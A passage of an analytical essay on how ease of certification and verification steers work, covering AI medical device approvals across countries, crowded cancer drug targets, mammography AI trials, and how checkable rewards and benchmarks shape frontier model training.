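Having customers in a field isn't enough to produce AI for it, either. Orthopedic and general surgeons receive large payments from device companies but little in connection with AI, according to an interview that Kaustav Shah, a physician who studies how health systems adopt technology, gave to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the AI payments went to doctors in imaging, heart and brain specialties, and Shah linked this to the images and signals these fields produce. The payment analysis covered only devices with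 FDA authorization, so it cannot show whether surgeons would have seen more AI under other rules.

### What insurers pay for

Companies also need someone to pay for their products. A US hospital or clinic can usually charge an insurer for using AI only if the service has a billing code. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the insurance claims of about 16 million adults from 2018 to 2023 for AI services with such codes. They found 14,133 uses, and 75 percent were for one service, which uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the heart's arteries. Almost all the other codes were also for analyzing images, though one was for heart signals and another for eye movements.

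Payment by code explains the stroke alerts less well. None of the codes that Zhang and colleagues searched for was for flagging a stroke or a brain bleed, yet at least 17 companies built such alerts. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began offering hospitals a temporary extra payment for Viz.ai's stroke software in October 2020, more than two years after the FDA authorized the software. The first companies may have hoped for such a payment but could not have counted on it.

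Software that finds polyps during a colonoscopy is a similar case. According to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, Medicare has no universal payment for AI-assisted colonoscopy, and hospitals generally absorb the cost. Companies still brought 16 such products through the FDA between 2023 and June 2026.

Hospitals can profit from software that has no billing code if it helps them do more of what insurers already pay for. Muehlematter and colleagues note that falling payments for imaging have pushed hospitals to raise productivity. A hospital paid per scan has more reason to buy software that speeds up reading than software that prevents future illness, because the savings from prevention may go to the insurer. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* lists several valuable uses that hospitals cannot bill for directly, including identifying high-risk patients and coordinating their care. It reports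 that hospitals consistently name the lack of direct payment as an important barrier to AI outside imaging.

Medical technology executives seem to worry more about sales than about approval. In a survey by BCG, a consultancy, and UCLA Biodesign, 68 percent were highly optimistic about getting their AI products approved, but only 50 percent were even moderately optimistic about commercial success. They were talking about products their companies had already chosen to develop, however. If companies drop ideas they expect to have trouble certifying, the remaining ones will look easy to approve.

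### Radiology under other approval systems

If American approval rules were the main reason for radiology's lead, countries with different rules should have a different mix of devices. Europe has no predicate route. Private organizations called notified bodies certify most medical devices there, and a company can choose which one to use. Muehlematter and colleagues compared AI devices that entered the two markets between January 2015 and March 2020. Radiology accounted for 129 of the 222 devices in the United States and 126 of the 240 in Europe. Of the European devices, 85 were in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer alone was responsible for meeting the rules.

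The radiology shares are similar partly because 124 devices were on both lists, 80 of them for radiology. Among the remaining devices, radiology accounted for 49 of the 98 sold only in the United States (50 percent) and 46 of the 116 sold only in Europe (40 percent). Large companies made less than a tenth of the devices in each of these groups, so scanner makers are unlikely to explain the gap. A ten-point difference between groups this small could still be due to chance.

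*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* allows a newer comparison, using lists from January 2026. Radiology made up 61 percent of the Australian listings and 76.5 percent of the American ones. Of the 54 Australian listings with no match on the FDA's list, only 23 were for radiology. However, the Australian list includes kinds of low-risk devices that the FDA's list leaves out.

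China's approval system is much more demanding. In *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, Zhang and Yan (2026) found 154 approved AI devices. China put 80 percent of them in its highest risk class, and 77 percent relied mainly on clinical trials. Only 8 percent relied on comparison with a similar product. Radiology still accounted for 69 percent of the devices, which Zhang and Yan attribute partly to the many CT scanners in Chinese hospitals and their fairly uniform use.

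| Market and period | Usual basis for approval | AI devices | Radiology's share | Radiology's share of devices not on the US list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 to March 2020 | Equivalence to a predicate | 222 | 58% | – |
| Europe, 2015 to March 2020 | Notified body, or the maker's own declaration | 240 | 53% | 40% |
| United States, to January 2026 | Equivalence to a predicate | 1,357 | 76.5% | – |
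| Australia, to January 2026 | Rules based on risk; can accept foreign approvals | 125 | 61% | 43% |
| China, 2020 to June 2025 | Clinical trial | 154 | 69% | Not known |

Companies in China also settled on the same tasks. The 154 approvals included 14 for software that finds lung nodules on CT scans and seven for software that flags brain bleeds. Fifteen types of product, each with at least three approvals, made up about half the total. Predicates cannot explain this, because most of these companies had to run trials. But the Chinese regulator publishes guidance for specific types of product, so later applicants may also know more than the first one did. A trial of lung-nodule software is also fairly simple, because researchers can compare its findings with experts' readings of the same scans.

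Radiology therefore leads under several quite different systems, which is strong evidence that American rules did not create its lead. The evidence is weaker on how large the lead would be without those rules, because many companies plan to sell in several countries. A European firm that hopes to enter the American market may choose its projects with the FDA in mind.

American rules seem to have more effect on what each product does, as Harrison.ai argued in its petition. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (Hillis, Visser and colleagues, 2024) compared the European and American versions of three companies' chest X-ray software. The European versions covered 124, 10 and 15 findings, while the FDA had cleared the same algorithms for 5, 2 and 1. One company's European product also marked the suspicious area on the image, while its American product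 only flagged the case. Hillis and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out new features to stay close to a predicate. Data cannot explain these differences, because the algorithms were the same. The data-and-payment view is therefore more convincing about why companies chose radiology than about why their American products are so narrow.

Newer European counts cover only radiology, so they cannot show whether its share has changed. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* counted 173 certified products in March 2023, and *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine* later reported 213.

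### Medical AI outside FDA review

Some medical AI needs no authorization, which gives some idea of what developers build when they don't need approval. Shah's examples are software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient and software that drafts replies to patients' messages. It is hard to prove that such software leaves out nothing important, yet companies built it and hospitals bought it. We would expect this if approval rules discourage work that is hard to certify.

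But note-taking also differs from the work the FDA reviews in ways unrelated to approval. It became practical on a large scale only with recent language models. Doctors can correct a note before they sign it, and they notice at once whether the software saves them time, so a hospital can judge the product without a long study. Many companies now sell similar note-taking software, so firms can settle on the same task even without a predicate device to draw them to it.

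The scope of FDA review may steer developers, since some already avoid medical claims so that their products stay outside it. A maker of note-taking software has a similar reason not to add suggested diagnoses, even if the same model could produce them.

Hospitals can also build models for their own use, and according to Freyer and colleagues, these need no authorization in the United States or Europe. They cite a review of research on AI for intensive care, in which more than 74 percent of early-stage models predicted deaths, complications or the course of an illness. Most of the more mature models analyzed images and video or helped manage ventilators. Predictive models seem less likely than others to get from research to practical use. Approval could be part of the reason, but a prediction also helps patients only if staff know what to do about it. And prediction was still the most common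 function among the intensive care devices that reached the market.

### How approval rules could amplify the other causes

Data and approval rules can both contribute to the pattern, because data that make software easier to build also make it easier to certify. A company can train stroke-alert software on some of the scans in a hospital's archive and test it on others. Since scans have a standard format, it can add more from other hospitals and other manufacturers' machines, as the FDA's special controls require. The maker of the treatment software would have to follow patients for a year, both to train its model and to test it.

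Suppose 100 companies each choose between a product that reads scans and one that works from patient records. The records product would bring in more revenue, with the difference spread evenly across the companies from zero to $10 million. Labelled scans already exist, so the scan product costs $4 million less to develop. If both products cost the same to certify, the 40 companies that would gain less than $4 million in revenue from the records product would choose scans. If the scan product also cost $3 million less to certify, 70 companies would choose it. Data would be the larger cause, but the approval rules would still have changed the choices of 30 companies.

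Suppose a public archive of patient records becomes available and cuts the $4 million gap in development costs and the $3 million gap in certification costs to $1 million each. Only 20 companies would still choose scans. An observer might credit better training data for all 50 companies that switched, although the fall in certification costs accounts for 20 of them. The same problem affects the evidence from intensive care, where bedside monitors supply data for both training and testing software.

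Nobody has measured these amounts for real companies. The ten-point gap in radiology's share between devices sold only in the United States and those sold only in Europe gives at best a rough idea of how much American rules add to that share. The gap compares American rules with European rules, which may also favor images, rather than with no rules.

### Tests that would separate the causes

A De Novo grant makes one type of product easier to certify without changing the data or what insurers pay. Researchers could count the companies that start work on a task before and after such a grant, and compare those counts with the counts for tasks that received no grant but have similar amounts of data, numbers of patients and prospects of payment. If data and payment explain the whole pattern, both groups of tasks should attract new companies at the same rate.

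Counting later clearances would not be enough, because they are bound to rise once a grant creates a new predicate. Researchers would need earlier signs of work, such as patents, registered trials or job advertisements. They would also have to account for what other companies learn from a grant, namely that a task is feasible and that someone expects to sell the product. A comparison with Europe could help, since an FDA grant creates no predicate there. If companies that sell only in Europe took up the task just as quickly, the news of a rival's success would probably be the reason. If the increase came mainly from companies seeking American sales, cheaper approval would be the more likely reason.

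A new billing code would allow a similar test of payment if the approval rules stayed the same. The effect of a new public dataset would be harder to interpret because it would make both training and certification cheaper. To separate the two, researchers could compare products that need authorization with models that hospitals build for themselves. Better training data should encourage development of both, while cheaper certification should encourage only the products.

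Rogers's study of reclassified devices used the same kind of before-and-after comparison, but for older types of device rather than for the first grant for a new type of AI. The studies by Alshahrani and by Lee and Youn count AI authorizations without comparing them with similar tasks that received no grant. Most of the earlier De Novo grants for AI devices have attracted followers, but without such a comparison nobody can tell how many would have built the same products anyway.

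## Whether crowding into certified tasks is wasteful

At least fifteen companies have FDA authorization for software that flags bleeding on a head CT scan. Knowing why they chose that task would not settle whether fifteen is too many.

### When one more product is a loss

A new product is wasteful if it adds little to what is already on sale and the people and money used to make it would have achieved more elsewhere. Companies have a reason to keep launching such products only if someone else bears part of the cost.

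Suppose a sixteenth bleeding alert costs $3 million to develop and certify and brings in $5 million. Of that, $4 million comes from hospitals that would otherwise have bought a rival's alert and been just as well served. The company profits by $2 million but adds only $1 million of value for $3 million of work. If its engineers could have spent the same $3 million on software that added $7 million of value, society is $6 million worse off than it could have been. If nobody knows how to build anything better, the loss is at most $2 million.

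In this example, as in the racing models, the harm falls on rivals, who lose sales. In medicine, it can also fall on insurers that pay for useless software and on patients who have unnecessary biopsies.

### What rivals can add

A second supplier may lower the price. A price cut by itself just moves money from the seller to the hospital, but society gains if a hospital that had no alert can now afford one.

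Later products can also be better. *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?*, by L.E.K. Consulting, which advises drug companies, lists several ways a new drug can improve on others that act on the same molecule in the body. For example, it may be easier to take, or it may treat a disease that the earlier drugs did not.

Replication is especially important in medical AI. According to Works in Progress, a tool's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital. A rival that trained its software on scans from elsewhere might succeed where the first product fails, but hospitals would benefit only if someone compared the two on the same scans.

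Rivals also provide insurance against one company's failure. If each company has a 50 percent chance of making a product that works, at least one of four will succeed 94 percent of the time. But the benefit of each additional company shrinks quickly. The chance that a sixteenth company succeeds when the other fifteen fail is less than one in 65,000.

### When everyone bets on the same idea

This calculation assumes that one company's failure makes another's no more likely, but companies that rely on the same idea can all fail together. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, distinguish whether an approach can work at all from whether a particular company's attempt at it succeeds. Suppose approach A has a 50 percent chance of being sound and approach B a 40 percent chance, and an attempt at a sound approach succeeds half the time. Two attempts at A then produce at least one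 success 37.5 percent of the time, and no number of further attempts at A could raise that above 50 percent. One attempt at each approach produces at least one success 40 percent of the time.

Two separate companies would still both choose A. In the model, companies that succeed share a fixed prize. A newcomer that joins its rival on A can expect 18.75 percent of the prize, compared with 17.5 percent if it tries B. A single company running both projects would try one of each, because it gains nothing from succeeding twice. Its projects would succeed 22.5 percent of the time on average instead of 25, but it would be more likely to end up with at least one working product.

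Arora and colleagues looked for this trade-off in 49,866 drug projects that companies started between 1996 and 2023. They grouped the projects by year and type of treatment and counted a project as a success if it reached human trials. In groups where the average company ran more projects, the projects had more diverse targets, the molecules that drugs act on. Groups with more diverse targets were also more likely to have at least one success, by roughly 20 to 28 percentage points for each standard deviation of diversity, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for.

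The evidence that diversity lowers the average success rate is weaker. Projects succeeded about 3 percentage points less often where companies ran one more project each, but this difference disappeared in a smaller sample that accounted for new scientific discoveries. The range of targets itself had no clear relationship with the success rate. It is also unclear how much diversity rises with company scale. The abstract reports that one more project per company raises diversity by over three standard deviations, while the main estimates imply about 0.8 standard deviations. None of these comparisons establishes cause. Most drugs that reach human trials never reach patients.

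The same data suggest that heavy crowding is unusual in early drug research. The average group had 11.6 projects spread across 9.8 targets, although the researchers left out groups in which every project had the same target. Companies running a single project also had an advantage that the model leaves out. They were the first to try a target for a given type of treatment in 55 percent of projects, compared with 46 percent for companies running several.

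### The rush into TIGIT drugs

TIGIT inhibitors, a class of cancer drug, show how expensive it can be when drug developers make the same bet. They block TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells, so that those cells can attack a tumor. Keytruda, one of the most successful cancer drugs ever sold, blocks a different protein with a similar role.

The essay *the ballad of tigit* traces the rush into TIGIT drugs to a trial that Roche presented in 2020. In the trial of 135 patients with lung cancer, 31 percent of those given standard treatment plus Roche's TIGIT drug responded, compared with 16 percent of those given standard treatment and a placebo. Other companies paid to enter the field, including GSK, which paid $625 million upfront in 2021 for rights to a rival drug.

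Results from larger trials were mostly disappointing. *TIGIT in cancer* reports that in Roche's main lung cancer trial, patients who took the drug survived a median of 23.1 months, compared with 16.9 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two more Roche lung cancer trials also missed their main goals, according to *Navigating the gut–metabolite–immune axis*.

In *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026) drew on two public trial registries and found 21 companies developing 30 TIGIT inhibitors. Between May 2016 and September 2025, nearly 49,000 patients enrolled in 220 trials, at an estimated cost of $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. By November 2025, no regulator had authorized any of the 30 drugs for sale, and companies had stopped developing eight of them, whose trials had enrolled nearly 15,000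 patients.

Failure alone doesn't make this a waste, because companies had to decide before they knew the result. According to *the ballad of tigit*, the failure was "predicted by absolutely nobody". Some companies also tested a different idea. Arcus and Gilead, for example, designed their drug to avoid killing the immune cells it was supposed to help, in case that was why the others had failed. AstraZeneca still has a TIGIT drug in eleven late-stage trials, and one of Roche's trials, in esophageal cancer, succeeded. Patients didn't necessarily lose by enrolling either, since many trials added the new drug to standard treatment.

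The timing of the trials is harder to defend. *The Right Key, the Wrong Lock* notes that most of the trials meant to support approval began shortly after Roche's promising early result, and that companies generally added their drugs to standard treatment in broad groups of patients. Many companies were therefore testing much the same idea before anyone knew whether it worked. Some could have saved much of the money by waiting for Roche's first large trials, though patients would then have waited longer for the later drugs if the idea had been right.

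In an earlier case, the companies had more warning. Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, studied 16 drugs that block the receptor IGF-1R, another cancer target. More than 12,000 patients took part in 183 trials costing over $1.6 billion, and none of the drugs won approval for cancer. In half of the published animal data the researchers analyzed, the drugs had reduced tumor growth by less than 50 percent.

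Both studies examined targets that had produced no approved cancer drug, so they can't show how often crowding fails to produce one. L.E.K. Consulting's count also includes successful targets. At the end of 2024, 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the industry's drug-target pairs (a drug with two targets counts twice). Each had at least 50 drugs in development, and TIGIT had exactly 50. The number of new targets entering development fell from about 100 in 2015 to about 30 in 2024, while the number of drugs in development nearly doubled.

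The count omits about 11,000 drugs with no specified target, which is more than half of those in development. L.E.K. also sells advice on which targets to pursue, so it has an interest in persuading companies to reconsider their choices. Its 37 targets include PD-1, the protein that Keytruda blocks, with 194 drugs. The hundredth PD-1 drug may add little, but earlier drugs have shown that blocking PD-1 works, so the later ones are unlikely to fail together as the TIGIT drugs did.

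The rush into TIGIT shows how much crowding can cost, but approval rules don't explain it, since no TIGIT drug had won approval and set a precedent to follow. A redundant bleeding alert should cost far less, because a company can test it on stored scans without enrolling thousands of patients.

Bleeding alerts resemble PD-1 drugs in that the first products showed the basic idea works, which here means that software can find a bleed. But hospitals buy the alerts because they also assume that patients do better when software moves their scans up the queue. If that assumption is wrong, all fifteen products fail to help patients, however accurate they are.

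### How many AI devices have been tested on patient outcomes

Few companies have tested that kind of assumption. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They collected clinical trial registration numbers from the FDA's public device summaries, checked them by hand, and searched for published results. They then sorted the trials by primary endpoint, the main thing each trial was designed to measure.

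Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered trial. In 28 of the trials, the primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. Three measured effects on hospital operations, such as efficiency. The remaining three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Only 12 of the 34 trials had posted results.

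The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes is probably higher than three. An FDA summary describes the evidence a company submitted for authorization, so a count based on these summaries can easily miss trials that began later. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not read every summary in full and may have missed companies' unpublished studies. The 1,357 devices also include CT and MRI scanners with AI features, and few people would expect a trial to show that a less noisy image extends lives.

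The figures fit the worry about easily certified work. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices (0.3 percent) had a registered trial, compared with 31 of the 298 devices in other specialties (about 10 percent). Radiology's large stock of predicates may be one reason. But scanners probably explain part of the gap. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not study devices without AI, so they can't tell whether the shortage of evidence is specific to AI.

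A device without an outcome trial may still help patients, but the count shows that hospitals usually choose among these products without knowing whether any of them improves patients' health. That makes it hard for them to judge whether a new one adds anything.

### Mammography software from 1998 to 2018

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to check is an easily certified tool that doctors have used long enough for researchers to see what it achieved. The FDA authorized it in 1998. Medicare began paying for its use in 2001, and radiologists received $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. According to Works in Progress, radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms by 2010.

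The software had done well in trials before it reached clinics, but in some reading tests it also led radiologists to recall more women without cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without software. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women whose cancer had gone unnoticed at screening and surfaced before the next round. With the software, the radiologists identified 42 percent of the cancers, up from 32 percent, but they also wanted to recall 24 percent of the women without cancer, up from 17 percent.

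A quarter of the women in that test had cancer, but in ordinary screening fewer than one in 100 do. Among 1,000 women, seven of them with cancer, the same changes would mean less than one extra cancer found and about 70 more healthy women called back. A trade-off that looks fair in a test set can therefore be a poor one in a clinic. The real figures would differ, because the cancers in the test were ones that radiologists had already missed once, and the test readers recalled far more women than radiologists do in practice.

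Results from clinics were worse. Works in Progress describes a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Other large studies had similar results. A comparison with double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, found that the software increased recalls but not the number of cancers found. Double reading found more cancers and slightly reduced recalls.

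Radiologists may have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw its marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without the marks found 68 percent. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that radiologists took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018, after 17 years. The waste had little to do with how many companies made the software, since a single supplier would also have wasted money and caused unnecessary biopsies if its product was used on three-quarters of mammograms. Medicare paid whether or not the software helped find a cancer, so the makers had little financial reason to find out whether it helped.

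### The Swedish trial

Despite that poor record, companies returned to mammography with better methods, and one of the resulting products has now gone through a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Researchers randomly assigned the women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

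The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to an earlier analysis of the trial summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
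|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check the second row. Cancers that appear between screenings tend to be more dangerous, and they include those that radiologists missed. Screening with AI had 12 percent fewer of these cancers, but chance could explain the difference. The researchers could conclude only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

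The table also gives reason for caution, because AI support led to 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer appearing between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within about two years without it. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Somewhat reassuringly, the software improved detection of invasive cancers but not of cancers still confined to where they began, which are less likely to become dangerous. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

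A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says the trial took place in one country, used one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and did not measure cost-effectiveness. Even so, the workload result is valuable in itself where radiologists are scarce, provided patients do no worse.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara, the software in the trial, also has FDA authorization, so the trial is an example of the later evidence that a count based on FDA summaries can miss. Abulibdeh and colleagues might not have counted the trial even if they had found it, because their list of patient outcomes leaves out cancers diagnosed between screenings.

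Software that detects polyps during a colonoscopy, another crowded task, has had similar success. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 percent when they did not. But most of the extra growths were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients developed cancer. In a separate study, doctors who had become used to such software found growths in 22.4 percent of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4 percent before they had ever used it. That study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the decline.

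### What separates the two mammography cases

The early software and Transpara did much the same task, which was about equally easy to certify both times. A developer can collect old mammograms, look up which women turned out to have cancer, and count how many cancers the software finds. Ease of certification therefore can't explain why the early software disappointed and Transpara did well.

Both the software and its role had changed. Works in Progress calls the early systems rudimentary, whereas *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as based on a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns from examples to recognize patterns in images. The early software added marks that a radiologist had to check, while the Swedish program used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Because these changes happened at the same time,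 nobody can say how much each contributed.

The timing of the evidence also differed. Medicare paid for the early software before anyone had established what it did in ordinary screening, and its use kept spreading for years. In Sweden, researchers compared AI-supported screening with the existing method in a working program and followed the women for two years to see which cancers screening had missed. Such a trial can stop a health system from paying for a useless product for 17 years, though it doesn't improve the software. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies funded the trial. A company would have less reason to pay for one, because it can get clearance without it and rivals would also benefit from proof that AI helps in screening.

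The trial tested only one product, so it can't show whether hospitals need ten. A company entering the market now can cite evidence that AI-supported mammography works, but whether its own product adds anything depends on how it compares with Transpara and the others already on sale. Researchers could compare the products by running them all on the Swedish mammograms, since they already know which of those women developed cancer.

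## How benchmarks and checkable rewards shape frontier models

Transpara's maker had to choose the task of reading breast images before building the product, whereas the developer of a frontier model can build one model that writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts. But the developer still decides which skills to improve first, and ease of certification can affect that decision in two ways. Benchmarks influence what developers aim for and advertise. Verifiable rewards influence which skills developers can train cheaply, and would even if nobody published a score.

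A task can be useful as a benchmark but not for training. A company could pay lawyers to grade a model's answers to 200 legal questions once, but it could hardly pay them to grade millions of answers during training.

### From an automatic check to a better model

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing software bugs. The developer collects programs with known bugs and writes tests that a repaired version of each program should pass. The model attempts each repair several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A computer runs the tests on every attempt and gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. The updated model repeats the process on more problems.

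One common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the method reinforces each success with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Training can require an enormous number of these grades. At a tenth of a cent each, a million automatic checks would cost $1,000, while a million specialist reviews at $50 each would cost $50 million. If the developer has to wait a year to find out whether an attempt worked, 100 rounds of training, each building on the last, would take 100 years.

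The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a general claim: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Wei listed five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at the same time.
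4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

Most benchmarks don't meet the fifth condition, but Wei points out that a developer can average pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a finer score.

As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions and that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. This is a weak test because researchers seldom build benchmarks for tasks they can't check, so there is no comparison group of uncheckable tasks on which progress might have been slower. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This prediction is hard to refute because a defender could explain any failure by saying the task wasn't solvable. The way training works supports the law better than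 the benchmark record does.

Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or software tests. Companies have the most reason to pay for this work where they expect the most revenue. If a company sells mainly to programmers, rapid progress in programming could therefore reflect demand as well as easy checking. Separating these two effects is as difficult as separating the effects of data and approval costs in radiology.

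### Why some tasks are hard to check

*LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) classifies tasks as subjective, easy to verify or hard to verify. The easily verified tasks include code with automatic tests, mathematical proofs and web searches, where a person can click a link to see whether it is real. But a working link doesn't show that the page supports what the model wrote, so even an easy check may cover only part of the task.

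Tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons. In one of Wei's examples, a new diet can be proposed in a sentence, but learning whether it is good for people would take years. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds tasks that are unsafe to verify, because the only way to see whether a solution works is to risk the harm it is supposed to prevent. Cheaper expert labor would help with checking the essay but do little to make the diet faster to test or the unsafe tasks safer to verify.

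Whether a task is checkable also depends on how good the attempts are. In the bug-fixing example, suppose an early model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Fewer than 1 percent of its groups of eight attempts would include a success, so it would learn almost nothing from the tests. If a later model succeeds once in ten attempts, 57 percent of its groups would include a success, and the same tests would become useful for training.

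A developer could give partial credit by grading an attempt to reproduce a scientific experiment against a list of requirements, but the list would separate better attempts from worse ones only after some of them met at least a few requirements. A task that looks uncheckable today may therefore be too hard for current models. However, better attempts would not shorten a year-long wait for results, and they may be harder to judge if the remaining mistakes are subtle.

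### When doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, modeled an economy in which the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For a task at position *i*,

cost to automate = *i* / *K*, and cost to verify = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*.

Here *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, *w* is the wage of a human worker, *t*(*i*) is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right, and *S* is people's stock of experience. Companies automate a task if doing so costs less than the wage. They can afford to verify the work if checking it costs less than a budget, *B*.

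Suppose the wage is 1 and *K* is 0.4, so companies automate the easiest 40 percent of tasks. With a budget of 2 and an experience stock of 4, they can afford to verify any task whose outcome appears within eight weeks. Suppose half of all tasks meet that limit, regardless of how hard they are to automate. The table shows what happens if *K* doubles to 0.8, using Catalini and colleagues' names for the four groups.

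| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: from 20% to 40% of tasks | Runaway risk zone: from 20% to 40% |
| **Too expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: from 30% to 10% | Pure tacit zone: from 30% to 10% |

The amount of automated work that nobody can afford to check doubles, and it could grow further if people lose the skill to check it. In the model, people gain experience by working or practicing and lose it over time. If AI takes over the tasks junior staff used to learn from and *S* falls from 4 to 3, companies can afford to verify only tasks whose outcomes appear within six weeks.

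Catalini and colleagues chose the formulas for these curves rather than estimating them from data, and they took wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. The conclusion that AI will eventually automate everything follows from dividing by *K*, since a large enough *K* makes any task cheap. Verification stays expensive because the formula ties it to human experience. The model helps work out what would follow if checking remained slow, but it can't show that checking will remain slow.

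*LLM verification* (2025) gives a reason for doubt by suggesting that language models may be better at checking work than producing it, in which case the cost of checking could fall quickly too. Catalini and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors will together miss only 1 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10 percent if they miss the same errors.

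How much AI referees can help probably depends on the task. *LLM verification* distinguishes properties that human judgment settles, such as whether people would find an essay clear, from facts about the outside world. A model might learn to judge the first kind with very few resources, but it still couldn't tell from a treatment plan whether the patient will be walking in a year.

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, companies have reason to deploy work they can't verify, because they collect the gains while others bear much of the risk. Without an approval regime, then, expensive verification might lead developers to sell unreliable products for hard-to-check tasks, rather than keep them away from those tasks, as expensive evidence does in the argument about medical devices.

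Catalini and colleagues suggest that buyers once favored checkable work. The first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Developers also had huge amounts of text, images and code to train on, so abundant data could explain this pattern, as with radiology's early lead. Murray's MIT Sloan article about the model, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, adds text summaries to the list. A reader can quickly see that a summary is clear but, as with hospital records, has to go back to the original to find what it left out, so buyers may have favored work that only seemed easy to check.

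### What developers advertise

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which benchmarks developers choose to highlight. They recorded every benchmark in the press releases and blog posts for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Developers highlighted at least one benchmark for 112 of the models, and the announcements included 231 different benchmarks in all. One researcher sorted the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, and the others reviewed the results.

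Developers had few benchmarks in common. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 percent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 were reported for only one model. The most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8 percent of the announcements studied, the tenth most common in 24.5 percent, and the fifteenth in 16 percent.

This may not be evidence against crowding, because two developers can use different benchmarks to measure the same skill. Counting benchmarks can therefore understate crowding, the opposite of the problem with FDA product codes. The researchers classified 10 of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics, at least in part, and another three as testing coding. A computer can check many of the answers in both fields.

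During 2025, however, developers gradually featured mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps) more often. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning were new that year.

### Steering or selective reporting

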